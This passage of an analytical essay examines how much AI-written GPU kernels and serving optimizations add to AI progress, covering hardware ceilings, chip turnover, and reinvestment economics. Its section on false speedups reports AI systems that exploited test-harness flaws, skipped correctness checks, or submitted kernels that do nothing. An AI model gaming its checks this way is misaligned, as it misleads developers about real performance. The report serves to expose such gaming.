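Failures also waste time that MFU usually leaves out. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3, about one every three hours, but still kept more than 90% of the time productive. Beam's training was productive for 77% of 21.9 days, although the cluster did other work for 1.7 of those days. A typical restart lost about an hour, because the chips took more than half an hour to return to 90% of normal speed. Before the last fifth of the training steps, Reflection installed fixes that raised the productive share from 73% to 92%, which meant 26% more progress per day at the same MFU.

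Multiplying Beam's average MFU of 18% by the 77% gives about 14% of the hardware's peak over the whole period. A rough check from the model's size and its 23.8 trillion training tokens gives 13%.

### The ceiling

A run at 40% MFU can become at most 2.5 times faster before it reaches the chip's peak. Cunningham and colleagues likewise note that a kernel at 50% efficiency can at most double in speed, whereas other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude. The next table compares the remaining room with their assumption that algorithmic efficiency triples every year.

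| Share of peak in use | Most that remains | Equivalent progress at threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 1.8× | 6.5 months |
| 40% | 2.5× | 10 months |
| 21% | 4.8× | 17 months |
| 14% | 7.1× | 21 months |

At tenfold a year, the highest estimate Cunningham and colleagues cite, a 2.5× gain equals less than five months of progress. The practical ceiling is also lower than 100%. If an H100 can achieve only the 794.5 trillion FLOP per second that the *Deep Ignorance* team assumed, a run at 40% could at most double in speed.

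A 1% cut in training time, like the one from AlphaEvolve's kernel, raises an MFU of 40% to 40.4%. About 91 such cuts would bring it to 100%. A more capable agent might find them faster, but it would then run out of them sooner. Progress could speed up for a while as AI systems close the gap, but utilization alone cannot keep it accelerating.

### Ways past the ceiling

The chip time a training run needs depends on four quantities:

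chip time = arithmetic the model needs / (peak speed × MFU × productive share of the time)

*Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) uses nearly the same formula to compare model designs. If the measurements are consistent, MFU and the productive share can't exceed 1, so the ceiling argument applies to them, but not to the hardware's peak speed or the amount of arithmetic a model needs.

**Lower precision** raises a chip's peak speed. When a chip already supports a shorter number format, switching to it is a software change, like writing a faster kernel. Developers can measure the speedup quickly, but they also have to check that the model learns equally well. DeepSeek's engineers first tried FP8 on models with 16 and 230 billion parameters and found a relative loss of accuracy below 0.25%. Nvidia's training software now also supports 4-bit formats. Reflection trained Beam mostly in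 BF16, so it left this speedup largely unused.

Using fewer bits per number can raise the hardware's peak throughput only so far. If each halving of the bits doubles the peak, going from 16 bits to 4 quadruples it, and only two more halvings remain before each number is a single bit. The real gain is smaller because only some operations can use the shorter formats, and converting between formats takes time.

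A redesigned model can need far less arithmetic. Zhao and colleagues consider DeepSeek-V3's performance comparable to or better than Llama 3.1 405B's, yet it needs about 250 billion FLOPs per training token, compared with about 2,450 billion for Llama. The chips in the two projects delivered similar speeds, 385 trillion FLOP per second for DeepSeek and 400 trillion for Llama, so each DeepSeek chip processed about nine times as many tokens per second. The reported MFU was nearly the same for both, so tracking only MFU would miss most of this improvement.

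This is the best reply to the ceiling argument, but it concerns a change in training method, which is a different kind of optimization. The gains from that change count towards algorithmic efficiency, so the threefold yearly improvement already includes them.

Part of such a gain can also disappear in practice. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) compares two hypothetical systems that train the same mixture-of-experts model. The model reaches a given quality 1.67 times as fast as a dense one with well-optimized software, but only 1.08 times as fast with poor software. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* found the same problem in real runs on 64 chips, where a design that led per FLOP for much of training lost that advantage once the comparison accounted for MFU.

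Each new architecture can therefore create more work for kernel and scheduling agents, but some of that work only recovers utilization lost in the redesign. If MFU drops from 40% to 20% with a new model and an agent restores it to 40%, the agent has doubled utilization, which is valuable, but has only returned it to its earlier level.

**Designing chip and model together** can change all the terms at once. DeepSeek's chips exchanged data much faster within a machine than between machines, so its engineers spread the experts across eight machines and sent each token to at most four. This at least halved the slow traffic compared with a token that needed all eight. Reflection made a smaller adjustment of this kind by changing the dimensions of Beam's attention layers to suit the available kernels, and saw no loss of quality. An AI system could search for such changes on existing hardware if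 it has enough compute for the training runs to test them.

Changing the chip takes longer. During training, each H800 uses up to 20 of its processing units for communication. Zhao and colleagues propose a separate processor for network traffic, which would free those units. To benefit, a developer would have to wait for a new generation of hardware and then retune many kernels.

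## Allowing for hardware replacement

AI developers keep adding new generations of chips, and a kernel tuned for one generation may run slowly on the next or not run at all. Unless someone recreates the saving on the new chips, it applies to a shrinking share of the developer's compute. How fast that share shrinks depends on how much of the code still works and how soon engineers or AI agents can rewrite the rest.

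### Why fast kernels don't carry over

The best block size for a kernel depends on how much fast memory is next to the arithmetic units. Each of the H100's 132 processing units has 228 kilobytes of this memory that programmers can use. The B200, from Nvidia's later Blackwell generation, has another 256 kilobytes per processing unit for the results of matrix multiplications. A kernel written for the H100 does not use this extra memory.

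New hardware can also change the special instructions a kernel needs to multiply matrices at full speed. Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues (2026) point out in *FlashAttention-4* that the H100's instructions do not work on Blackwell. The H100 had introduced matrix instructions that 128 threads execute together and a separate unit for copying data, so kernels written for the older A100 need a new structure to benefit from them.

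New hardware also speeds up some operations more than others. From the H100 to the B200, peak matrix speed rose from about 1,000 to 2,250 trillion FLOP per second. But a processing unit on the B200 computes no more exponentials per clock cycle than one on the H100, and reads its shared memory no faster. Code that kept the matrix units busy on the H100 can therefore leave them idle on the B200.

### FlashAttention on three generations of chips

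FlashAttention, a series of attention kernels that Tri Dao and colleagues began in 2022, is the best-documented case. For a text of 32,768 tokens, attention produces a table of about a billion scores. An operation called softmax turns the scores into weights, computing one exponential per score. Standard code wrote the whole table to the chip's main memory and read it back. FlashAttention works through the table in blocks that fit into fast memory, without ever storing the whole table. According to *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of attention methods, this made attention two to three times as fast as the standard code in PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library.

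FlashAttention-2 followed in 2023 and spread the work better over the chip's processing units. Both versions date from the A100 generation, so the second improved performance on existing hardware rather than adapting the program to new hardware.

On the H100, FlashAttention-2 reached only 35% of peak speed, while good matrix multiplication kernels reached 80–90%. *FlashAttention-3* (Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues, 2024) attributes this partly to FlashAttention-2's use of A100 instructions. The larger problem was that it copied data, multiplied matrices and computed exponentials in sequence, although the H100 can do all three at once. For a common layer size, the exponentials take about half as long as the multiplications, so doing them in turn leaves the chip's matrix units idle for a third of the time.

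FlashAttention-3 assigns some threads to copying data and divides the others into two groups, so that one group can compute exponentials while the other multiplies. In one test, this alternation raised the speed from 570 trillion FLOP per second to between 620 and 640 trillion. The finished kernel reached 740 trillion, or 75% of peak.

Exponentials became a bigger bottleneck on Blackwell because matrix multiplication doubled in speed per cycle while exponentials got no faster. Zadouri and colleagues calculate that a B200 processing unit needs 1,024 clock cycles for the multiplications in one block and 1,024 for the exponentials. At the H100's rates, the same block needs 2,048 and 1,024 cycles. If the two steps ran one after the other, the block would therefore take 2,048 cycles instead of 3,072, making it only 1.5 times as fast.

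FlashAttention-4 computes 10–25% of the exponentials with a polynomial, on general-purpose arithmetic units that would otherwise be mostly idle. Earlier versions rescaled their partial results whenever a larger score appeared, but FlashAttention-4 does so only when the scale is off by a factor of more than 256, and corrects any remaining difference at the end. It reached 1,613 trillion FLOP per second, or 71% of peak.

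| Chip | Share of peak before the rewrite | After the rewrite | Wait from the first chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 35% with FlashAttention-2 | 75% with FlashAttention-3 | About two years |
| B200 | Roughly 26–34% with Triton, 55–65% with cuDNN 9.13 | 71% with FlashAttention-4 | Seven to nine months for first code, over a year for the paper |

Triton is a higher-level language for writing kernels, and cuDNN is Nvidia's own library. Their shares in the table come from dividing 71% by FlashAttention-4's reported speedups, and they are approximate because those speedups vary with text length.

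The waits are based on Epoch AI's quarterly chip estimates, in which the H100 first appears in the third quarter of 2022 and the B200 in the last quarter of 2024. By the time FlashAttention-3 came out in July 2024, Nvidia had supplied about 2.1 million H100s and H200s (the H200 is a version of the H100 with more memory). Many of them probably ran something better than FlashAttention-2, because cuDNN already had an attention kernel that used the H100's new instructions. Zadouri and colleagues published *FlashAttention-4* in March 2026, but according to their post about it, the code was first released eight months earlier. Newer versions of cuDNN use many of FlashAttention-4's techniques and run at similar speed.

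Part of this work is already losing value. Nvidia doubled the rate at which its later Blackwell chips, the B300 and GB300, compute exponentials, which makes the polynomial less useful on those chips. The next generation, Rubin, has redesigned matrix units and 224 processing units, up from the B200's 148, according to Nvidia's *Inside NVIDIA Rubin GPU Architecture*. IT-Online's *Nvidia kicks off next-generation AI with Rubin* (2026) quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promising a new generation every year.

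### AI agents on new chips

In *AVO*, Chen, Ye and colleagues at Nvidia (2026) tested whether an AI agent could improve on FlashAttention-4. They ran a coding agent based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 for seven days without human help. It tried over 500 ideas on B200 chips and kept 40 successive versions of an attention kernel. The best version reached 1,668 trillion FLOP per second, about 74% of the chip's peak.

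With causal attention, where each token attends only to earlier ones, the kernel was 5.0–10.5% faster than FlashAttention-4 and 0.4–3.5% faster than a recent version of cuDNN. Without that restriction, it was 1.8–2.4% faster than cuDNN on long texts, but on shorter ones the differences were within measurement noise. The agent optimized the kernel on the same test cases that the researchers used for the final comparison, which may make the result look slightly better than it is. The agent needed only 30 more minutes to adapt the kernel to a common variant of attention, on which the kernel was up to 7.0% faster than cuDNN.

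Chen and colleagues note that FlashAttention-4 and cuDNN each took months of manual work on Blackwell. Comparing that with the agent's seven days is misleading, because the agent had FlashAttention-4's source code among its reference materials. It improved a solution that people had already found, and people can still do that too. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, September 2026) reports a kernel 7.3% faster than FlashAttention-4 on average over 24 cases.

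The agent's kernel would also save little time in training. It covers only the forward pass, in which a model processes its input. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about 2.5 times as much matrix arithmetic, so the forward pass is about 29% of the total. If both passes run equally fast and attention takes 20% of training time, a forward pass that is 10.5% faster cuts training time by about 0.5%, and one that is 3.5% faster cuts it by about 0.2%.

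AI agents can save more where no good kernel exists yet. Meta uses an agent system called KernelEvolve to write kernels for the models that choose advertisements, which run on Nvidia, AMD and Meta's own MTIA chips. *KernelEvolve* (2025), by Meta's KernelEvolve team, estimates that writing a kernel by hand takes two to eight weeks of expert work per platform, and reports that the system cuts this to hours. In one test, the system wrote correct code for 160 PyTorch operations on each of three platforms. At two to eight weeks each, those 480 kernels would take one engineer between 18 and 74 years, although many are probably simple enough to take much less.

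A missing kernel can hurt performance more than a slow one. If even one data-preparation step has no kernel for the new chip, Meta may have to run the preparation on separate processors and send the results over the network. For one model, this raised the 99th-percentile response time from 61 to 97 milliseconds. Meta also reports speedups of up to 17 times over PyTorch, but that is a maximum measured against general-purpose code, so it is a poor guide to the average saving.

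*A Case Study of a Multi-Agent Kernel-Optimization Loop* (Chun, 2026) tested agents on FuriosaAI's RNGD, a chip that language models had rarely seen in training. The agents summarised the documentation, measured the chip with small test programs and recorded what its compiler would accept. In 12 days they made three kernels for a 12-billion-parameter model 9.3 times as fast, on average, as the official versions. The official versions may have been poor, so it is more convincing that each kernel took at most 1.25 times as long as the chip needs just to move the model's weights.

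This work still depends on people to varying degrees. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) describes agents that used about 1.9 billion tokens to write B200 kernels without any handwritten code. At an assumed average of $2 per million tokens, that would cost about $4,000, a trivial amount if the kernels run on thousands of chips. In *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (2026), however, agents with human help produced kernels between 1.12 and 29.68 times as fast as the contest baseline, and fully autonomous agents produced slower ones. Companies are adopting such systems anyway. In September 2026, the software company Databricks described its own in *Achieving Extreme Efficiency through Specialized GPU Kernel Generation*.

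### Speedups that were not real

In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced that its AI CUDA Engineer had found kernels 10 to 100 times as fast as PyTorch's. According to Jack Clark's newsletter Import AI (2025), a Twitter user examined some of the kernels and found that the system had exploited a memory flaw in the test program, which in a number of cases let it avoid the check for correct results. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reports that outside testers could not confirm the speedups. Sakana acknowledged that the system had found other loopholes. In a statement copied on the web page *AI CUDA Engineer*, the company apologised, said it had tightened its tests and promised to revise the paper.

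Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* lists similar tricks on KernelBench, a set of kernel-writing problems. Some kernels do nothing, yet pass because the test reads memory that still holds the right answer from an earlier run. In other cases, the model writes a new kernel that its program never calls, or the program calls an existing library instead.

The hardware limit provides a quick check on claimed speedups. If the old kernel runs at 5% of the chip's maximum speed for that operation, a kernel that does the same work can be at most 20 times as fast, so a claimed 100-fold speedup must come from an error or from leaving work out.

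A weak baseline can inflate a speedup even when the kernel is correct. Diario TI's *La IA escribe kernels para GPU* describes a stricter version of KernelBench with hidden inputs and a PyTorch baseline that uses a faster number format. In this test, the average speedup of the best of seven models fell from 1.43 to 0.88, which is slower than PyTorch. Unlike the agents at Nvidia and Meta, the models couldn't revise their code after seeing the results, so the test is weak evidence about those agents.

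### How fast a saving loses value

Epoch AI estimates that the world's total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Suppose an agent finds a 1% saving that works on every chip installed today but on none installed later. After t years, the old chips provide 1/3.3ᵗ of all capacity, so the saving falls to:

saving after t years = 1% / 3.3ᵗ

After one year it is worth 0.3% of the total, and after two years 0.09%. The table shows the same calculation for two other growth rates from Epoch AI, one for all Nvidia chips since 2019 and one for OpenAI in 2024 and 2025.

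| Growth in capacity per year | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3-fold (Nvidia chips) | 0.43% | 0.19% | 0.08% |
| 3.3-fold (all AI chips) | 0.30% | 0.09% | 0.03% |
| 4-fold (OpenAI) | 0.25% | 0.06% | 0.02% |

The absolute saving doesn't shrink while the old chips keep running. It only becomes small next to everything the developer has added since.

This is an extreme case because it assumes that nothing carries over and that every added chip is of a new type from the first day. If half of the saving carried over, it would still be worth 0.55% after two years of 3.3-fold annual growth. In practice, developers also keep buying the same chip for years. Epoch AI's estimates imply that the number of H100s and H200s grew 93-fold in two years, from about 39,000 at the end of 2022 to 3.6 million, while total capacity would have grown about elevenfold at the same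 3.3-fold annual rate. A saving specific to the H100 would therefore have grown more than eightfold as a share of the total before it began to shrink. Epoch AI also finds that Nvidia's older generations fall below half of the company's cumulative computing power only about four years after their introduction.

The formula's assumption that every old chip stays in service works in the other direction, because a developer that retires old chips loses the saving sooner.

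### What faster retuning adds

If an AI agent can tune software for a new chip in days instead of weeks, the developer gets full value from the chip sooner. Suppose a generation of chips does most of a developer's work for 52 weeks, all the chips arrive at the start, and the software runs at 70% of its final speed until it has been tuned. If manual tuning takes eight weeks, the chips do the equivalent of 49.6 weeks of work at full speed. If AI does the tuning in one week, that rises to 51.7 weeks, or 4.2% more work from the same chips.

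| Tuning time by hand | Tuning time with AI | Extra work from each generation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 1 day | 1.1% |
| 8 weeks | 1 week | 4.2% |
| 8 weeks | None | 4.8% |

The 70% is a guess, and a longer delay would raise the gain. If attention takes 20% of training time with FlashAttention-3, switching to FlashAttention-2 makes the whole run take 1.23 times as long. An agent that wrote FlashAttention-3 on the day the first H100s arrived would have let developers do 23% more training for almost two years. This is an upper estimate because alternatives faster than FlashAttention-2 existed for part of that period and most of the chips arrived late in the period.

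Delays may also waste more computing power than they used to. Nvidia supplied about 6,000 H100s in that chip's first quarter and about 200,000 B200s in the B200's first quarter, so slow software now limits the performance of far more chips from the start.

Still, the gain raises the level of efficiency but not its long-run growth rate. If every hardware generation delivers 4.2% more than it would have, efficiency still rises by the same percentage from one generation to the next. Progress is faster only while tuning times are falling, and in the example even instant tuning could add only another 0.6 percentage points. A better agent could also find faster final kernels, but the hardware limits how fast they can run.

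The effect could be larger if fast retuning changes which chips developers buy or how often chip companies redesign them. Developers often avoid unfamiliar chips because the software is poor, and the results from Meta and FuriosaAI's chip suggest that agents can reduce this problem. Switching to cheaper chips would again be a one-time saving. To raise the growth rate, agents would have to help each new generation of chips arrive sooner or improve more than the last, which also depends on chip design and manufacturing.

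### Optimizations that outlast a chip

Every rewrite of FlashAttention has kept its original idea of working in blocks without storing the full table, as well as some of its scheduling rules. In causal attention, later parts of a text take longer to process because they attend to more tokens. FlashAttention-4 starts with the longest jobs, so that no processing unit is still working on one after the others have finished. FlashAttention-3 also uses this rule, which FlashAttention-4 describes as independent of any particular chip.

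AlphaEvolve's rule for assigning jobs to machines should also keep working when the hardware is replaced, since it doesn't depend on a chip's instructions. It could still need an update if the mix of jobs changes.

Compiler improvements can also outlast a change of hardware. A compiler translates a programmer's code into a chip's instructions, and Triton's compiler does part of this translation in a form shared by Nvidia, AMD and MTIA chips. A rule that removes wasted work at that stage can help on all three. Meta has over 8,000 Triton kernels that could benefit. But portable code can be slow, and FlashAttention-4 was 2.1 to 2.7 times as fast as Triton on the B200. Stashuk and colleagues beat FlashAttention-4 with an extension of Triton, though they did so by tuning their kernel for Blackwell, the B200's architecture.

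Unlike kernels, circuit designs save more as hardware is replaced. A better arithmetic circuit, like the one AlphaEvolve found for Google's TPUs, saves nothing on existing chips. If designers put it into every new chip and capacity grows 3.3-fold a year, the circuit will be in 70% of capacity one year after the first of those chips arrive and 91% after two. By then, a 1% saving from the circuit would be close to its full value, while a 1% saving from an old kernel would have shrunk to 0.09%.

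## Following the saved compute into larger training runs

A saving from a kernel or a circuit improves the next model only if the developer uses the freed compute. A larger training run improves the next model directly, and more experiments help researchers find better methods. Serving more users or lowering prices contributes to AI progress only if it brings in money that the developer then spends on research, and buying fewer chips does not contribute to it.

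Competition discourages developers from buying less compute. In its review of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that frontier capabilities are likely to become widely available in less than a year. A developer that kept its savings instead of training more capable models would therefore soon lose its market advantage, because customers could get the same capabilities elsewhere.

### From compute to capability

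The ECI can be used to estimate how much capability a larger training run adds. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method behind it, which also rates the difficulty of each benchmark and can therefore compare models that never took the same tests. The method assumes nothing about how capability depends on training compute, so researchers can use its scores to study that relationship. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

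Cunningham and colleagues compared ECI scores with training compute across many models and found a slope of about 6.5 points per unit of the natural logarithm of compute. They assume that a gain in algorithmic efficiency has the same effect as an equal gain in compute, which gives:

gain in ECI points = 6.5 × ln(new effective compute / old effective compute)

With 1% more effective compute, the gain is 6.5 × ln(1.01), or about 0.065 points. By comparison, one Epoch AI analysis puts the frontier's pace at 14 points a year since September 2024, and another puts it at about 15 points a year since April 2024.

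| Increase in effective compute | Gain in ECI points | Equivalent progress at 14 points a year | At 15 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.065 | 1.7 days | 1.6 days |
| 10% | 0.62 | 16 days | 15 days |
| Doubling | 4.5 | 117 days | 110 days |
| Tenfold | 15 | 390 days | 364 days |

AlphaEvolve's 1% saving on Gemini's training was therefore worth less than two days of progress, even if Google put all the saved compute into a larger run. A benchmark could not detect such a gain. Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for GPT-5.5 Pro, for example, is almost six points wide, so even a doubling of effective compute would be hard to see in a single model's score.

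The formula suits a faster kernel better than a new training method. A faster kernel gives the developer more compute, which is what the slope measures. A new method may work well only in large runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which capability equals compute times the smaller of compute and algorithmic efficiency. If both start at 100, capability is 10,000. Doubling only algorithmic efficiency leaves it at 10,000, while doubling both raises it to 40,000. They cite evidence that past algorithmic progress helped large runs more, though probably not to this extreme.

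The slope of 6.5 points may be too steep, because models trained with more compute also tend to be newer, and the slope across all models may include some of the benefit of newer methods. Meta trained all three sizes of Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, so the 405-billion-parameter model took about 50 times as much compute as the 8-billion-parameter one. Epoch AI's table scores them at 129.0 and 115.4, a slope of 3.5 points per unit of the natural logarithm of compute. At that slope, a 1% gain is worth less than a day of progress, though the two scores are uncertain enough that 6.5 is still possible.

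Larger runs also explain only part of recent progress. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4, including OpenAI's o3, used less than three times its training compute. Tripling compute adds about 7 points, but o3 scores 21 points above GPT-4, so at least two thirds of the improvement must have come from something else, such as better methods and data.

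### What OpenAI did with a much larger saving

OpenAI had the chance to save far more than 1% when it developed GPT-5. Developers first pre-train a model to predict text and then post-train it, partly with reinforcement learning. Around September 2024, researchers developed post-training techniques for models that reason at length before they answer. Epoch AI estimates that these techniques cut the pre-training compute needed for a given performance by roughly a factor of ten. In its example, a developer that had spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get the same performance by spending $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on post-training.

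If OpenAI had put that whole saving into the final run, GPT-5 would have used about as much training compute as GPT-4.5. GPT-5 scored 12 points higher than GPT-4.5, although it very likely used less training compute.

Epoch AI gives two reasons why OpenAI didn't scale up post-training on a larger model. The company would have needed more experiments and more high-quality training data than it had. It was also short of time, because Anthropic's models had been consistently better at coding and many people had expected a model called GPT-5 as early as November 2023. Saved compute therefore doesn't always go into a larger run. The conversion from 1% to 0.065 points assumes that the developer has the data, experiments and time to use the extra compute.

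The shortage may have been temporary. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that started at 1% of the pre-training budget would match that budget after eight months, and any further increase would mean a much larger run. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

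OpenAI was still on course to spend about $4 billion more on research and development compute in 2025 than in 2024, even though training had become cheaper. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, also said that it would bring "well over 1 million GPUs" online by the end of 2025. The saving on the final run can't have paid for much of this. In the illustration it comes to $180 million, less than 5% of the $4 billion increase. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 may actually have cost a little under $500 million to train, but saving nine tenths of that would still cover only about a tenth of the increase.

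### When a lower price leads to more spending

Economists call it a rebound effect when people use more of a service because it has become cheaper. In *The Coal Question* (1865), the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines increased Britain's total use of coal, because they made steam power worthwhile in more places. The same could happen with AI if a faster kernel makes each token cheaper and users then buy many more tokens.

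The outcome depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. Suppose a developer earns 100 from its users and spends 60 on serving them. A faster kernel cuts the cost of serving each token by 10%, and the developer either keeps its old price or lowers it by 10%.

| What happens | Tokens sold | Revenue | Cost of serving | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
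| Before the faster kernel | 100 | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Price stays the same | 100 | 100 | 54 | 46 |
| Price falls 10%, elasticity 0.5 | 105 | 95 | 57 | 38 |
| Price falls 10%, elasticity 1 | 111 | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Price falls 10%, elasticity 2 | 123 | 111 | 67 | 44 |

With an elasticity of 2, the developer spends more on serving than it did before the kernel became faster, which is the effect Jevons described. But it has less left for research than if it had kept its old price. In this example, the price cut leaves more for research only if the elasticity is above about 2.3.

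Competitors may force the developer to lower its price, in which case its customers keep most of the saving. A falling price per token is therefore poor evidence that savings are funding research, since the same price cut can leave a developer with more money or less.

### Savings and investors' money

Most of the money developers spend comes from investors. Cunningham and colleagues report that AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, but that developers' budgets depend largely on investors' expectations rather than on current revenue. A rising compute budget is therefore also weak evidence of reinvestment.

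The effect of a saving depends on how much the developer would have spent without it. If investors have fixed the budget in advance, the developer reinvests the saving automatically, because the same dollars buy slightly more computing. But the gain is small compared with the growth of the budget. OpenAI's projected increase from $5 billion to $9 billion is 80% in a year, and at that rate the budget grows by 1% about every six days.

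Better models can lead investors to contribute more, though, so part of their funding is a result of earlier progress. Among other things, Cunningham and colleagues would like developers to help measure how strongly investors respond. An improvement like GPT-5's 12 points could plausibly change what investors are willing to pay, but a gain of 0.065 points seems very unlikely to.

### How much compute a better model pays for

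In their model with economic feedback, Cunningham and colleagues assume that compute accumulates in proportion to output, which for a single company means its revenue. Suppose the company doubles its training compute and its AI model gains 4.5 points. The loop through revenue accelerates by itself only if those 4.5 points more than double the company's revenue, and so more than double the rate at which it adds compute.

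If revenue triples in a year while the frontier gains 14.5 points, each point corresponds to about 8% more revenue. At that rate, doubling training compute would raise revenue by about 41%, well short of the 100% needed.

By the same calculation, a 1% gain in training compute leads to a further gain of about 0.5%, then 0.25%, and so on, for a total of about 2%. This closely matches the invented example at the start, which had a multiplier of 0.5. The revenue loop roughly doubles the value of a saving before the further gains become negligible. It may also be slow, because the company has to win customers and wait for chips.

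The estimate could be too high because it credits better models with all of the revenue growth, although sales staff and new products surely contributed. It could also be too low because it leaves out investors, who may respond more strongly than customers do, and any direct help the better model gives researchers. The multiplier would reach 1 only if revenue grew about ninefold a year with the same capability trend. Cunningham and colleagues mention Anthropic as an exception to the threefold trend, so a single company might come closer to ninefold growth. But revenue that one developer takes from another doesn't increase what the industry as a whole can spend.

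### The loop through the whole economy

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a larger version of this loop. AI takes over some human tasks, which raises economic output. Part of the extra output pays for more compute. That compute runs more AI workers and trains better models, which raise output again. The model also includes a technological loop, in which AI helps with research on algorithms, chips and other products, and progress in one field makes research in the others more productive.

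In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues model growth as becoming explosive if the two loops together outweigh diminishing returns to research. This requires each dollar the economy spends on running AI to eventually return more than a dollar of output. If AI automates the same share of tasks in every sector, including research, growth becomes explosive once that share passes 13%. Automating 8% of tasks is enough to double the long-run growth rate.

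Automating a task in chip research does about ten times as much to bring about explosive growth as automating a task in final goods production, because returns to research have diminished much more slowly in hardware than elsewhere. If that is right, an agent that speeds up chip design could matter more in the long run than one that speeds up kernels, although it would take years to have an effect.

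The result that attracts the most attention comes from a simulation by Davidson and colleagues, based on trends in AI progress. In the simulation, a singularity occurs within six years if software research is fully automated and other sectors are 5% automated. A singularity here means that output in the model becomes infinite. This can't literally happen, so the result is best read as growth accelerating until the model no longer applies.

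The simulation starts with software research fully automated. Anthropic's Favaro and Clark wrote in 2026 that AI had not reached that point, so the simulation is not a forecast for today's AI systems. Starting from a collection of 1% savings found by agents under human direction is very different.

The result also relies on combining tasks with a Cobb-Douglas function, in which an abundance of one kind of work can make up for a shortage of another. Suppose AI performs 13% of all tasks and does a thousand times as much of each one as people used to. Under Cobb-Douglas, this multiplies total output by about 2.5 (1,000 to the power of 0.13), and more AI work would raise it further. If the economy instead needs all tasks in fixed proportions, Amdahl's law applies, and output can rise by at most 15%, as people move from the automated tasks to the others.

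Davidson and colleagues regard such bottlenecks as an important feature of AI and acknowledge that the six-year calculation leaves them out. They reply that growth can still become explosive if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough. They add that even without bottlenecks, an economy only slightly above the threshold might take many decades to reach the singularity. So reaching the threshold, where AI does 13% of the work, would not mean that a singularity is six years away.

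Another objection is that standard growth models assume doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. An article from Epoch AI argues that this is implausible, because some research has to happen in sequence and people can only divide the work so far. Its author still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion, but later than these models imply.

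All this work comes from a fairly small group of people. Basil Halperin is an author of both economics papers, and the one by Cunningham and colleagues builds on the other's framework, so the agreement between the papers is not independent confirmation. Another author, Anton Korinek, now works at the Anthropic Institute but did the research at the University of Virginia.

### Limits on chips, power and capital

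The economic loop works only if developers can turn money into compute. They need chips, electricity and data centre sites, and extra revenue doesn't produce any of these immediately. Cunningham and colleagues cite *The Economist*'s count of at least 20 American data centre projects stopped by local opposition in the first three months of 2026. Projects cancelled over three years add up to $85 billion.

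Capital may also run short. If OpenAI's spending on research and development compute kept growing by 80% a year, it would rise from $9 billion in 2025 to about $3.2 trillion in 2035, roughly a tenth of current annual US output. Spending would have to slow long before then unless AI had made the economy much larger. Cunningham and colleagues call this possibility running out of GDP. The economic loop is supposed to prevent it, but output would have to grow fast enough to keep up with the spending.

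These limits may be some years away. In a report commissioned by Google DeepMind, Epoch AI examined possible shortages of compute, power and data up to 2030 and concluded that each could probably be overcome. This is evidence that developers can keep scaling for a while, though it doesn't show that they will. The forecast also ends just when the spending totals become hardest to finance.

If hardware growth slowed, software savings would matter relatively more. The world's AI computing capacity is growing 3.3-fold a year, so new chips add 1% about every three days. If capacity grew by only 10% a year, adding 1% would take more than five weeks, and an agent that found a 1% saving every week would contribute more compute than all the new chips. But developers could then no longer use their extra revenue to expand capacity quickly, so the feedback loop would have to depend almost entirely on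 better software.

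## Counting the extra AI research workers that cheaper inference buys

If AI agents do part of a developer's research, halving the computing each agent needs doubles the number the developer can run on the same chips. More efficient inference helps research as soon as engineers install the new software, because it applies to models the company already has, while more efficient training helps only after the developer has trained a new model.

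Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, likens cheaper inference to population growth among automated researchers. The size of that population is:

agents = compute set aside for agents / compute each agent needs

Cutting cost by 20% allows 1.25 times as many agents (1/0.8), while increasing speed by 20% allows 1.2 times as many.

### AI systems that made AI cheaper to run

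The best-documented cases come from OpenAI. A chip that serves a model works on many requests of different sizes at once. OpenAI used to split the requests into a fixed number of chunks to balance the work between the chip's computing cores. *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, analysed weeks of user traffic and wrote rules that adapt the split to it. These rules made token generation over 20% faster.

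Two further gains came from GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model in July 2026. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) reports that the model autonomously rewrote the kernels that serve users, and that this and its other kernel work cut serving costs by 20%.

GPT-5.6 Sol also improved its own draft model, a small model that predicts the next few tokens. The main model checks all the predictions in one pass, and each correct prediction saves a separate pass. GPT-5.6 Sol ran hundreds of experiments on the draft model's size and structure, launched its training, and intervened when hardware failed or the training became unstable. The efficiency of token generation rose by more than 15%.

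| Change | What it replaced | Reported gain | Agents on the same chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for splitting requests | Fixed number of chunks | Over 20% faster generation | About 1.2× |
| Kernels | Earlier production kernels | 20% lower serving cost | 1.25× |
| Draft model | Earlier draft model | Over 15% more efficient generation | About 1.15× |
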